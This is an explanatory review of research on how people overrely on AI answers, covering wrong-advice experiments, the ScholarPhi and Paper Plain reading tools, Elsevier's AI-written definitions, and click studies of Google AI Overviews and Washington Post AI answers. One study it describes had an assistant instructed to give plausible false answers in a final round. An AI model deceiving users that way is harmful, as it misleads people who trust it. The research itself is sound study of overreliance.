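Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people with AI consulted it on 4.53 of the six questions when paid for accuracy and 5.27 when not. Payment also led them to answer "I don't know" more often and get more answers right, though they remained far behind people without AI on both counts. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would add fewer "I don't know" answers among people with AI, but none of the three experiments with payment supported this. The increase was about the same with AI as without it.

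Under the payment rule, it makes sense to answer only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. Even people without AI fairly often answered when they should have declined. In the third experiment, the paid participants without AI had an average confidence of only 37.7 but declined just 21% of the questions. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering seemed worthwhile to them. Based on the figures from the fourth experiment, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents, so both would have done better to decline every question.

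The participants with AI may have been acting reasonably. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model was likely to get wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten has good reason to accept its answer, and a confidence of 76 would be rather cautious.

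Newer models do much better on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on five of the six and failed only on the hardest, about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. It probably would, because the participants had little way of telling that the advice they received was bad. In that case, many people who would have said "I don't know" would answer correctly instead, but on the hard questions they would be just as sure of a wrong answer.

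The experiments also don't show how people who rejected the AI's answer found a better one, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants searched the web or asked another model.

### When the source is one click away

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (March 2026), Møller, Pierri and colleagues gave people the source as well as the AI. The 917 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed 8,253 tasks. Each person answered three questions in each of three rounds, on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three YouTube videos, and each answer was in exactly one of them. Some people had videos of under a minute and others had videos of one to five minutes.

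One group had only the videos. The others could also question an AI assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For some of these people, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds. In the third, without warning, it followed instructions to give plausible but false answers, and more than 90% of its answers were wrong.

The share of participants who accepted the false answers without checking them against the video was highest, at 51.3%, in the group with longer videos, where checking took more time. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, a helpful one or a deceptive one. A few people did become suspicious. With short videos, the share who asked the AI and then checked the video was 7.9% with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one.

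Accuracy depended heavily on whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, the results were roughly as follows:

| Relevant part of the video | No AI | Helpful AI | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 86% | 93% | 81% |
| Not watched | 50% | 85% | 20% |

People who watched the relevant part of the video lost only about five points when the AI was deceptive, so most of them evidently believed the video over the assistant. The large losses were among people who did not watch it. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention, although the researchers did not assign people to watch, and those who watched may have been more careful to begin with.

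The table understates one harm of the AI, because people watched less when they had it. Without AI, people watched the relevant part of the video before answering 75% of the questions. With the deceptive AI and longer videos, they did so for 40%. For someone who would have watched the video, asking the AI instead barely changes the chance of being right if the AI is right (85% instead of 86%), but lowers it to 20% if the AI is wrong. People with AI did finish the longer-video tasks about 25% faster over all three rounds.

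A helpful AI raises accuracy by 35 points for someone who would not have watched the video anyway. The same assistant can therefore help one person a lot but not be worth using for another, even if both use it in the same way.

In the film experiments, confidence more than doubled with AI. Here it barely changed, probably because people with the videos were already very confident, most of them with good reason. People who relied on the AI felt about as sure as people who had seen the evidence for themselves.

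Some features of the study may have encouraged people to skip the videos. The instructions let them answer however they preferred and did not mention a reward for accuracy. Møller and colleagues also stress that the results depend on the trust people built up in the first two rounds. This trust makes the experiment more realistic in one respect, since most people who encounter an error in an AI answer have already seen many good answers.

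### Help that people turn down

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at Wharton gave people reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to answer some problems correctly and others wrongly. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

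By the earlier formula, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than 62% of the time before people did better without it. This is surprising, given that people accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The problems were probably so tricky that many people would have got them wrong anyway, so the chatbot's wrong answers didn't make their results worse.

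Researchers have measured error rates for AI Overviews that are well below both 20% and 62%, so people who treated the Overviews as the participants in these experiments treated their aids would still gain accuracy on average. But both figures come from comparing people who used a machine with people who worked unaided. For someone who would otherwise read the source carefully, the fairer comparison is with people who watched the video. Participants who skipped the video and got a correct AI answer were barely more accurate than those who watched it.

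People accept wrong advice less often in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. They relied on some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most, and they generally did better than people or the assistant working alone.

Other studies find that people trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

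Algorithm aversion and automation bias may arise in different situations, although they seem to contradict each other. People who already have an answer tend to stay close to it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, although moving further would have made them more accurate. Their own participants often had no answer of their own, and most of the students in the flight simulator were busy with the joystick. People who look something up usually don't know the answer either, so they are probably more likely to accept an error than to reject good advice.

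The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* fit this explanation fairly well. They guessed before seeing two AI systems' suggestions, and they missed good advice more often than bad advice misled them. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little and some weak ones too much, while middling teams struck the best balance. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of the systems was right. If one system repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team missed the other's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

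## ScholarPhi and automatic definitions inside scientific papers

In the experiments on wrong advice, people made mistakes because a machine gave them false information. Readers can also make mistakes when everything on the screen is true, if they assume nothing is missing. This happened in a test of ScholarPhi, a research prototype that adds definitions to scientific papers. Head, Lo and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*.

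A single paper can contain hundreds of symbols, abbreviations and invented terms whose meanings are specific to that paper. Before building ScholarPhi, the researchers watched nine people read a scientific text of their own choice for forty minutes. Eight ran into a term that confused them. Many guessed the meaning or read on, hoping for an explanation, because looking it up would have interrupted their train of thought. ScholarPhi was meant to make looking up terms easy enough that people would do it.

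### How the tool works

The software starts from a paper's TeX source, the code many authors use to typeset their papers. It gives each term and symbol its own color, recompiles the paper, and uses the colored pixels to locate each one on the page. It then searches elsewhere in the paper for definitions, such as the noun just before the symbol in "the encoder E", and attaches them to the term or symbol.

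Words that have a definition are marked with a faint dotted underline. Clicking one opens a small box, or tooltip, directly below it. If the paper defines the word more than once, the tooltip shows the most recent definition before the click. In one paper on clustering, the letter k first refers to the components of a statistical model and later to a number of clusters, and the tooltip gives the right meaning in each place. The method would fail if an author went back to an older meaning without saying so.

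A link next to the definition, such as "page 2", scrolls to the original sentence and highlights it. The designers added it because four people who tried early prototypes asked for a way to jump to the passage. The testers wanted to judge whether a definition was relevant, and one suspected that the software had extracted some definitions wrongly.

The tooltip also has buttons that open lists of all the definitions found, the formulas that define a symbol, and the passages that use it. A "declutter" feature fades every sentence that does not contain the selected word. Readers can also click an equation to label all its defined symbols at once, or consult a glossary at the front of the paper.

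### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

Head and colleagues tested the tool with 27 researchers, 18 of them doctoral students. Everyone read the same paper on natural language processing and used three interfaces: a plain PDF reader with ordinary text search, a version with only the declutter feature, and the full tool. They answered one question with each interface and had four minutes per question. They had to find which model did best in a table of results, which texts a dataset came from, and what the capital letter T meant.

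| Measure | Full tool compared with plain reader | Declutter only compared with plain reader |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 45.4 seconds less | 16.8 seconds less (not significant) |
| Share of the paper viewed | 25 points less | 14 points less |
| Ease, on a five-point scale | 1.70 higher | 0.78 higher |
| Confidence, on a five-point scale | 0.78 higher | 0.19 higher (not significant) |
| Correct answers | no difference | 15 points more (not significant) |

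With the full tool, people saw less of the paper and felt surer of their answers, but they were right no more often. That looks like an illusion of clarity, though the average accuracy combines two opposite results. People did very badly with ScholarPhi on the question about T but better on the questions about the table and the dataset, so some of their extra confidence was probably justified. Confidence is also averaged over all three questions, so we can't tell how sure people were of their wrong answers about T.

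Only nine people answered each question with each interface, and even a 15-point difference in correct answers was not statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in accuracy. It also tested the tool on only one paper, which the researchers chose partly because its notation is inconsistent.

### The letter T

The paper uses T in at least three ways: for the size of a vector, as part of the symbol for a layer of a neural network, and to mark the transposition of a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns. The paper does not define all of these. To answer the question correctly, readers had to select every sense in which the paper used T and no others.

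Nearly everyone who used the full tool got this wrong. They expected the list of definitions to contain every sense of the symbol, and it didn't.

The list was incomplete because the paper never states some of the meanings, so software that copies definitions would have missed them too. Faulty extraction was not the cause, since Head and colleagues had prepared the definitions by hand to test the design separately from the algorithms.

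The links back to the source could not reveal the problem either. A reader who followed every link would have found a genuine definition each time, because a missing sense has no entry and so no link. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, following the links took very little effort (c) but had almost no chance of revealing this error (d). The students in the flight simulator faced a similar problem when their aid failed to report an event, although their gauges showed it.

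People with the plain reader had no list, so they had to search for T and look at how the paper used it. This took longer but could reveal meanings that nobody had defined. Declutter keeps this advantage because it highlights a symbol wherever it appears. ScholarPhi's list of usages offered much the same information, but someone who believes they have the full answer has little reason to open another list.

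Readers could reasonably expect a complete list. Hovering over a button showed how many definitions the tool had, and the button was gray if there were none. Readers could therefore tell when the tool had found nothing, but not when it had found only some of what they needed.

One remedy would be to show the gaps. ScholarPhi already recorded where each symbol appeared, so a note above the list could have warned that T might have other, undefined meanings in the paper. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests language models on mathematical conjectures, similarly instructs the model collecting the definitions a conjecture depends on to report any that exist only in another work and any it cannot resolve. Such reports could help readers too, though they would reveal only the gaps that the model notices.

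### How many definitions software can find

The definitions that ScholarPhi's users saw were much better than software could have produced at the time. On a standard benchmark, the team's best model reached 73% precision (the share of extracted definitions that are right) and 74% recall (the share of existing definitions that the software finds). In an initial test on the paper used in the study, precision was 24% and recall was 6%, mainly because the model's training data contained no mathematical symbols or terms coined for a single paper.

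Language models have made extraction easier, but choosing the right definitions is still difficult. In *SciDef*, Kučera, Mandl and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 268 definitions that people had found and checked in 75 papers, mostly about media bias. The setup with the highest coverage matched 86.4% of the human-checked definitions in the test papers, but it proposed an average of 39 definitions per paper, while the annotators had found about five. The setup with the best overall score matched 69.7% and proposed 12 per paper. It scored 0.397 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding the human-checked definitions and penalizes irrelevant extras.

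These figures are not directly comparable with those for ScholarPhi, because definitions of media bias are written in ordinary sentences and the researchers accepted fairly loose matches. Several of the best setups also used small or older models, such as Qwen3-30B and a version of DeepSeek V3, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better. Kučera and colleagues recommend using such models to collect candidate definitions and having people check the results when the stakes are high.

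Even high recall can leave many lists incomplete. If software finds each definition with probability r, and a term has n definitions in a paper, the chance that it finds all of them is

rⁿ

provided that the misses are independent. With three definitions, a tool that finds 86.4% of them produces a complete list about 64% of the time. At 69.7%, the chance falls to 34%. A tool can show more candidates to raise r, but readers then have to sort through them, which is the kind of work it was meant to save. And r covers only the definitions that authors write down, so a perfect score would not have completed the list for T.

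### Paper Plain

The related prototype Paper Plain helps people without medical training read medical research. It takes definitions from Wiktionary and a medical vocabulary database. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote plain summaries of each section. A sidebar lists key questions about the paper, such as what it found, with short generated answers and links to the relevant passages.

In *Paper Plain*, August, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people ten minutes to read each of two papers, one on lupus and one on herniated discs. Each person used two of four interfaces, which ranged from a plain PDF reader to the full tool.

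| Measure | Plain PDF reader | Full Paper Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (median, out of 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Felt understanding (median, out of 5) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Confidence of having all the relevant information (median, out of 5) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Comprehension questions right (mean, out of 7) | 3.50 | 3.67 |

The third row shows results for the same belief that misled ScholarPhi's users. Readers with Paper Plain were much surer that they had found everything relevant, yet they missed almost half of the comprehension questions, which the researchers had chosen with help from two practicing physicians. One participant navigated the paper by clicking the sidebar questions and trusted them to lead to the information needed, but the sidebar, like the list of meanings for T, covered only part of what mattered.

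However, the comprehension test did not measure what readers learned from the sidebar's short answers, because August and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that the sidebar did not answer. Readers' stronger feeling of understanding may therefore have been partly justified. Paper Plain also helped people get through the paper. Everyone who used it finished, while several people with the plain reader got stuck in dense background sections, and four of them hurriedly scrolled to the end when they had a minute left.

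One participant relied entirely on the generated answers for one paper. They rated their understanding 5 out of 5 and gave the paper the easiest possible rating, but got only two of the seven questions right, about what guessing would achieve. This is only one case, but it illustrates how a reader can mistake understanding the summary for understanding the paper. Another participant compared every summary with the original because a machine had written it. They found no false statements, but noticed that the summaries sometimes left out important details, such as the percentage of patients who recovered after surgery.

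An example August and colleagues use to illustrate the tool has the same weakness. The original passage discusses two experimental lupus drugs, one that had produced controversial results and another that had failed to meet the main goal of a mid-stage trial. The generated answer describes a single drug that is not yet approved but "seems to help them". A patient who read only this answer would not learn about the failed trial. A current model would probably write a better summary than GPT-3 did, but readers would still need the original to find out what the summary left out.

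### From copied definitions to generated ones

ScholarPhi and Paper Plain are part of a larger effort to make papers interactive. *The Semantic Reader Project* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes ten prototypes tested with more than 300 people, and a free public reader that adopts their features as they mature. In February 2023, this reader was available for more than 369,000 papers.

As in ScholarPhi, users of the public reader click a term with a dotted underline to open a box with its definition. But a language model now generates the definition from the term's context in the paper, according to the Allen Institute for AI's product page, *Semantic Reader*. A small gray note below the definition reads "AI-Generated Using This Paper".

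This could solve part of the problem with T. A model can infer from an equation that T marks a transposed matrix, even if the authors never say so. But readers can no longer tell from the definition alone whether the authors stated the meaning or the model inferred it. The note identifies the paper, which may be dozens of pages long, while ScholarPhi linked to a particular sentence.

### The dispute over ScienceDirect

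The publisher Elsevier also attaches definitions to terms in scientific papers, but it takes them from other publications. Some terms in articles on its platform ScienceDirect link to "topic pages", which offer a short definition and excerpts from reference works. Elsevier's *Trusted research in the age of AI* dates these pages to 2017 and describes their summaries as the work of subject-matter experts. In June 2025, the company began using AI to generate the definitions at the top of these pages.

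That August, Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, looked up "domain-general" cognition and found a definition that did not match how cognitive scientists use the term. The last line identified it as an "AI-generated definition". Van Rooij checked the linked paper and concluded that it did not use the term in an unusual way. LLRX's *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge* (2025) contains van Rooij's account and the emails that followed.

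Van Rooij asked Elsevier whether authors had consented to such links in their articles and whether the company knew that the definitions were spreading misinformation. The helpdesk first replied that the summaries were not AI-generated and that experts had written the extracts. Van Rooij sent a screenshot of the label, and later that day another employee apologized and confirmed that a language model had written the definition. This employee had asked the developers to review the definition and remove it if appropriate.

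The answer about consent changed too. The first employee said authors agreed to the links when they signed their contracts, while the second said no consent was needed because publishers own the rights to the papers.

The first employee's mistake is understandable, because topic pages combine generated definitions with excerpts that experts wrote. Readers could easily make the same mistake and trust a generated definition as they would an encyclopedia. The label should prevent this, but even van Rooij noticed the label only after reading the definition and finding it strange.

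#### Elsevier's position

Elsevier presents its topic pages as a quick introduction to an unfamiliar subject. According to its help page *What is a topic page?*, updated in March 2026, AI extracts and summarizes each definition from a relevant source. Elsevier reports a "77% rate on relevance" for the definitions and says it aims to improve this. It does not explain there how it measures relevance, and the figure is not an accuracy rate, because a relevant definition can still be wrong. If the figure means that 23% of definitions are irrelevant, that is a high rate for pages aimed at newcomers.

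Another help page, *AI on ScienceDirect*, covers the platform's AI features more generally. In it, Elsevier acknowledges that AI processing may introduce inaccurate information and that nobody reviews each response before readers see it, though it says it has rigorous quality checks. It advises readers to verify the sources, compare the text with other reliable material and, if possible, ask an expert. This is sensible advice, but following all of it for a definition would take far more time than the topic page saved.

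Van Rooij argues that language models cannot produce reliable definitions at all and that Elsevier should remove the feature. The examples in the complaint do not establish this, because they are errors that an expert came across rather than a random sample, and other research has found that most AI answers to ordinary questions are accurate. Van Rooij's narrower point is more convincing. Experts can recognize a bad definition immediately, but students, who are the most likely to need a topic page, often cannot.

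Elsevier had faced a similar complaint a few months earlier about text attached to a single paper. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that the chemist Madison Williams-Hoffman found AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract of her article on radioactive particles from British atomic tests in Australia. They described the study as based on three measurements, when it was based on 51. The error apparently came from mixing up the study with earlier research that it cited.

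Elsevier replied that the feature was a short test, that it had clearly marked the text as AI-generated, and that links to the sources encouraged readers to verify it. Checking was easy here because the full article was on the same page. But Williams-Hoffman said she would "toss" a paper in her field that had analyzed only three samples. A reader who tossed the paper because of the false number would never reach the correct one in the methods section.

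## AI summaries above search results at Google and The Washington Post

Readers can check a ScienceDirect summary against the article on the same page, but on a search page they have to click to see a source. Websites and browsers can record those clicks, so researchers have been able to follow tens of thousands of people through ordinary searches. The records are good evidence of what people opened but weak evidence of what they understood or believed.

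### From copied answers to written ones

Search engines showed answers above their results before they used language models to write them. A featured snippet is a box at the top of the page containing a passage that software has copied from a website. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler note in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (2022) that earlier researchers had found such boxes in 13% to 27% of searches.

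Bink and colleagues asked 96 people in Britain four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction helps with lower back pain. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which bring together the clinical evidence on a treatment. Most people in a pilot study had been unsure about all four questions. Participants answered a question, looked at a page of search results, rated the credibility of each result and then answered again. One of the four pages had ten ordinary results. The other three had a featured snippet above nine ordinary results, and the snippet was correct, incorrect or the opposite of the participant's first answer.

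People tended to overestimate the credibility of the snippets and often changed their answers after reading them, especially if they had been unsure. Correct snippets made people's decisions more accurate, while incorrect ones led to more harmful decisions. Snippets would probably have less influence on people who already knew something about the subject.

Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, then tested questions that have no single right answer, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The 182 participants had no strong views beforehand. The results page gave both sides about equal space and participants could open the pages, but they still tended to move toward the side the snippet took, and they adopted its reasons. The experiment suggests that one prominent passage can influence readers more than the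 nine results below it, although changing one's mind about school uniforms isn't an error.

Google began adding AI Overviews to its search results in 2024. They are usually harder to check than featured snippets. A reader who doubts a snippet can open its one source page and search for the exact words. An Overview rewords material from several pages, so a reader may first have to work out which page a sentence came from. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, the median Overview cited eight pages.

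### How often people see an Overview

In July 2025, Google reported that more than 2 billion people a month were using AI Overviews. The feature had spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025.

How often an Overview appears depends heavily on what people search for. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in March and April 2026. About half concerned sports, and only 13.7% of all the searches produced an Overview. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches that about a thousand Americans made on their own computers early that year and found that 42% triggered an Overview.

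People who ask Google to explain something are therefore much more likely to get an Overview than people who type in the name of a team. A false sense of understanding would also matter most for the people who want an explanation.

Overviews are short and contain few words that signal doubt. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected Overviews for thousands of questions that people had typed into Google. The Overviews averaged 83 words, and tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up about 1% of the text. Such words made up 2.5% of the answers that a small OpenAI model gave without searching the web. Differences between the two companies' models may explain some of this gap, but the OpenAI model's share also fell, to 1.5%, when it could search. Plainer wording gives readers fewer signs of which sentences are doubtful, though it is not necessarily a fault,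 because an answer based on a source often needs fewer hedges.

### What Pew's panel clicked

The best-known figures on clicks come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. These adults made 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an Overview. The median Overview was 67 words long.

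Pew had the address of every page that panelists visited but not copies of the search pages they saw, so it ran each search again in April. It saved the results, any Overview and up to three of the sources the Overview cited. It then compared these links with the next address the panelist had visited to see whether the person had clicked a link, searched again, gone to another site or stopped browsing, which Pew defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds.

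| What people did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% of visits | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

Clicking was uncommon even without an Overview. After about two-thirds of all searches, people either went elsewhere on Google or left without clicking a result.

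#### Allowing for different kinds of search

Overviews appear more often for long searches and for questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowed for this with a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A click rate of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. In simplified form, their model is

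log(odds of a click) = panelist's usual level − 0.68 × Overview + terms for the wording of the search

where "Overview" is 1 if the page had one and 0 if it did not. Since e^(−0.68) is about 0.51, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when there was an Overview. The unadjusted percentages give almost the same ratio, 0.49. Differences between panelists and in the wording of their searches therefore seem to explain very little of the gap in clicks.

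The result for ending the session is less uniform. With the other features at their baseline, an Overview raised the odds of ending the session by about 61% for searches that were not questions, but by only about 18% for questions, which are the searches that most often produce Overviews. People who asked questions were more likely to stop after one search whether or not there was an Overview.

#### Weaknesses of the data

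Chapekis and colleagues say that their data cannot show cause and effect. The regression controls for the length and phrasing of a search, but not for what the person wants. Someone looking for a film's release date needs only one line, and Google may be most likely to show an Overview for searches like that. Those people would click less often than other searchers even without an Overview.

Running the searches again in April is another weakness, because some pages that had an Overview then may not have had one in March, and vice versa. If these mistakes were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they were, so the real difference could be larger.

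The 1% figure for clicks on cited sources may be slightly too low because Pew counted only the first three links, the most that Google highlighted on a desktop without a further click. But Pew also counted clicks toward the Overview when the link appeared both there and among the ordinary results, which pushes the figure up. Clicks on cited sources would be rare even if the true figure were 2% or 3%.

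Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing. The claim that the searches were skewed is hard to accept without more detail, since they were whatever the panelists typed in a month and the panel was designed to represent the country. The criticism of the method is stronger, because Pew compared different searches. A better test would randomly show or hide the Overview for the same kinds of search.

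### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen ran such a test in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome and had them install an extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

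PPC Land gives the figures from the June 2026 revision of the paper. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose Overviews were hidden. When the Overview was visible, 73% of these searches led to no outside clicks, compared with 54% when it was hidden.

Of every 100 searches with an Overview, 73 ended without a visit to another site, but about 54 of those would have ended that way without it. The Overview accounts for the other 19. That is a large effect, though much smaller than a reader might infer from the 73% alone.

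When a search did not trigger an Overview, there was nothing for the extension to hide, and both groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft). So the groups evidently did not differ in their general willingness to click.

The Overview's position also seems to matter. Hiding an Overview at the very top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one further down made no difference. However, Google chose the positions, so the searches with a lower Overview may have been of a different kind.

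Hiding the Overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for people who were comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 for everyone else. The increase was also larger for people who said they trusted AI more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

#### Fewer visits and the same satisfaction

Google has described the clicks that remain as "higher-quality". If Overviews mainly saved people from pointless visits, a larger share of visits by people without Overviews should have been short. Agarwal and Sen found that people with and without Overviews were about equally likely to return to the results or leave within ten seconds, and spent about as long on the pages.

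In a survey at the end, people rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 in both groups. Overviews therefore did not make people feel noticeably better informed, which counts against a strong illusion of clarity. But the questions were about Google in general, and more than half of the searches had no Overview, so a small effect could easily have been too diluted to show up in the average.

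People with Overviews also visited fewer pages and felt just as well served. They may have got the same information with less effort, or they may have learned less without noticing, which would be an illusion of clarity. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it asked people to rate the information and did not test what they knew.

The remaining 295 participants went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. They clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches for people who used Google as usual. They were also about a point less satisfied. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

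### How many claims the cited pages support

Whether it matters that people skip the sources depends partly on how well the sources support the Overviews. Xu and colleagues' searches produced 7,583 Overviews, and they were able to check 7,491 of them. A language model gave each of the 98,020 claims in them one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
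| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported. For instance, one Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Such contradictions are the clearest failures, and a court in Munich has considered who is liable for a false Overview.

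The labels seem reliable. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two, the model had rated the Overview too favorably.

#### Unsupported does not mean false

Most unsupported claims were in the "omitted" group, and many of those may be true. One Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the website AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the site may still have had tickets.

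The researchers did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the cited links, so some claims they counted as unsupported probably had support there. If that were true of every unsupported claim in an Overview that cited such a page, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

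Weather claims were also a problem because Google takes forecasts from a live feed, and the temperatures had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages, often hours or days later. Only 48% of claims in the category that included weather appeared to have support, compared with 94.8% for health, the highest of any category.

A supported claim can still be false, because the cited page may be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured whether Overviews match their sources, not whether the Overviews are true.

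They also did not measure whether Overviews leave out important conditions or exceptions that are in the source. "Omitted" in their table means the reverse, that the sources lack something that is in the Overview. An Overview could therefore score 100% and still mislead its readers, much as ScholarPhi's list of genuine definitions misled people about the letter T.

#### From single claims to whole answers

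A reader sees a whole answer, not a single claim. If each claim has a chance u of being unsupported and the claims are independent of each other, the chance that an answer with n claims has at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 0.11 and eight claims, this comes to 1 − 0.89⁸, or about 61%. With the lower rate of 5.3%, it is about 35%. If only outright contradictions count (2.7%), it is about 20%.

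The real claims were not independent. For the median Overview, which had 12 claims, the formula gives a 75% chance of at least one unsupported claim, but Xu and colleagues found at least one in only 58% of Overviews. Part of the difference arises because Overviews vary in length and short ones are less likely to contain an unsupported claim. The rest probably comes from clustering. If a model confuses two events with similar names, several claims are wrong together, and one outdated weather page can make a whole row of temperatures look wrong. In 64 Overviews, no claim had support, which would almost never happen with 12 independent claims.

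Because unsupported claims cluster in certain answers, more answers are entirely sound than the simple formula suggests, and the rest contain more unsupported claims. A reader who finds one unsupported claim in an Overview therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of it.

Readers cannot always find the cited page among the ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results. But results from other websites can provide an independent check, as the Daily Mail headline did for Stephen Punwasi.

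### AI answers in The Washington Post's search

The Washington Post tried a similar design on its website before launching a product called Ask The Post AI. Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, it randomly assigned readers to one of two groups when they first used the site's search. The 26,639 readers in one group saw a ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles it drew on, above the same kind of list. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*.

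| Next action after a search | Change with AI answers |
|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 21 points lower |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 5 points lower |
| Opened an article that the answer cited | 14 points higher |
| Searched again without opening an article | 11 points higher |
| Ended the session | about 21% in both groups |

People clicked far fewer ordinary results at both Google and the Post, but at the Post, clicks on articles cited in the summaries made up for two-thirds of the loss. Post readers were also no more likely to leave.

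Readers given AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but made 29% more searches, so the average reader opened about 6% more articles in total (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). Whether AI answers appear to reduce or increase reading therefore depends on whether articles are counted per search or per reader.

People may have searched more because a good answer made them curious about something else, or because they had to rephrase the question after a poor one. Lee and colleagues did not ask readers whether the answers had satisfied them.

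They report that readers' total consumption of information rose by 82%, their largest figure, but this measure counts an AI answer as soon as it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone reads or understands it. Time on the Post's site rose by only 13%.

The random assignment was imperfect. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly in what they had done before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimates.

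### Why Post readers opened more of the sources

The Google and Post figures come from different designs, so only large differences between them mean much:

| | Google, Pew | Google, Agarwal and Sen | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Compared different searches | Hid Overviews at random | Added answers at random |
| Use of cited sources | 1% of visits | About 8% of clicks | 14 points higher than without AI answers |
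| Searches per person | not measured | No significant change | 29% more |

The figure of 8% comes from Agarwal and Sen's own article about the experiment for ProMarket, an economics site at the University of Chicago.

Part of the contrast may come from how clicks were counted. At the Post, an article counted as a cited source if an AI answer in the same session had already cited it, even if the reader found it in the ordinary list. Some of the 14 points could therefore be ordinary search clicks counted as clicks on cited sources. This can't explain all of the contrast, because Pew used a similar rule and still found only 1%.

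The readers also wanted different things. People who search a newspaper's website have already chosen the newspaper and probably want to read its articles. Many people who search Google want a phone number, a date or a score, and once they have it, they don't need an article on the subject.

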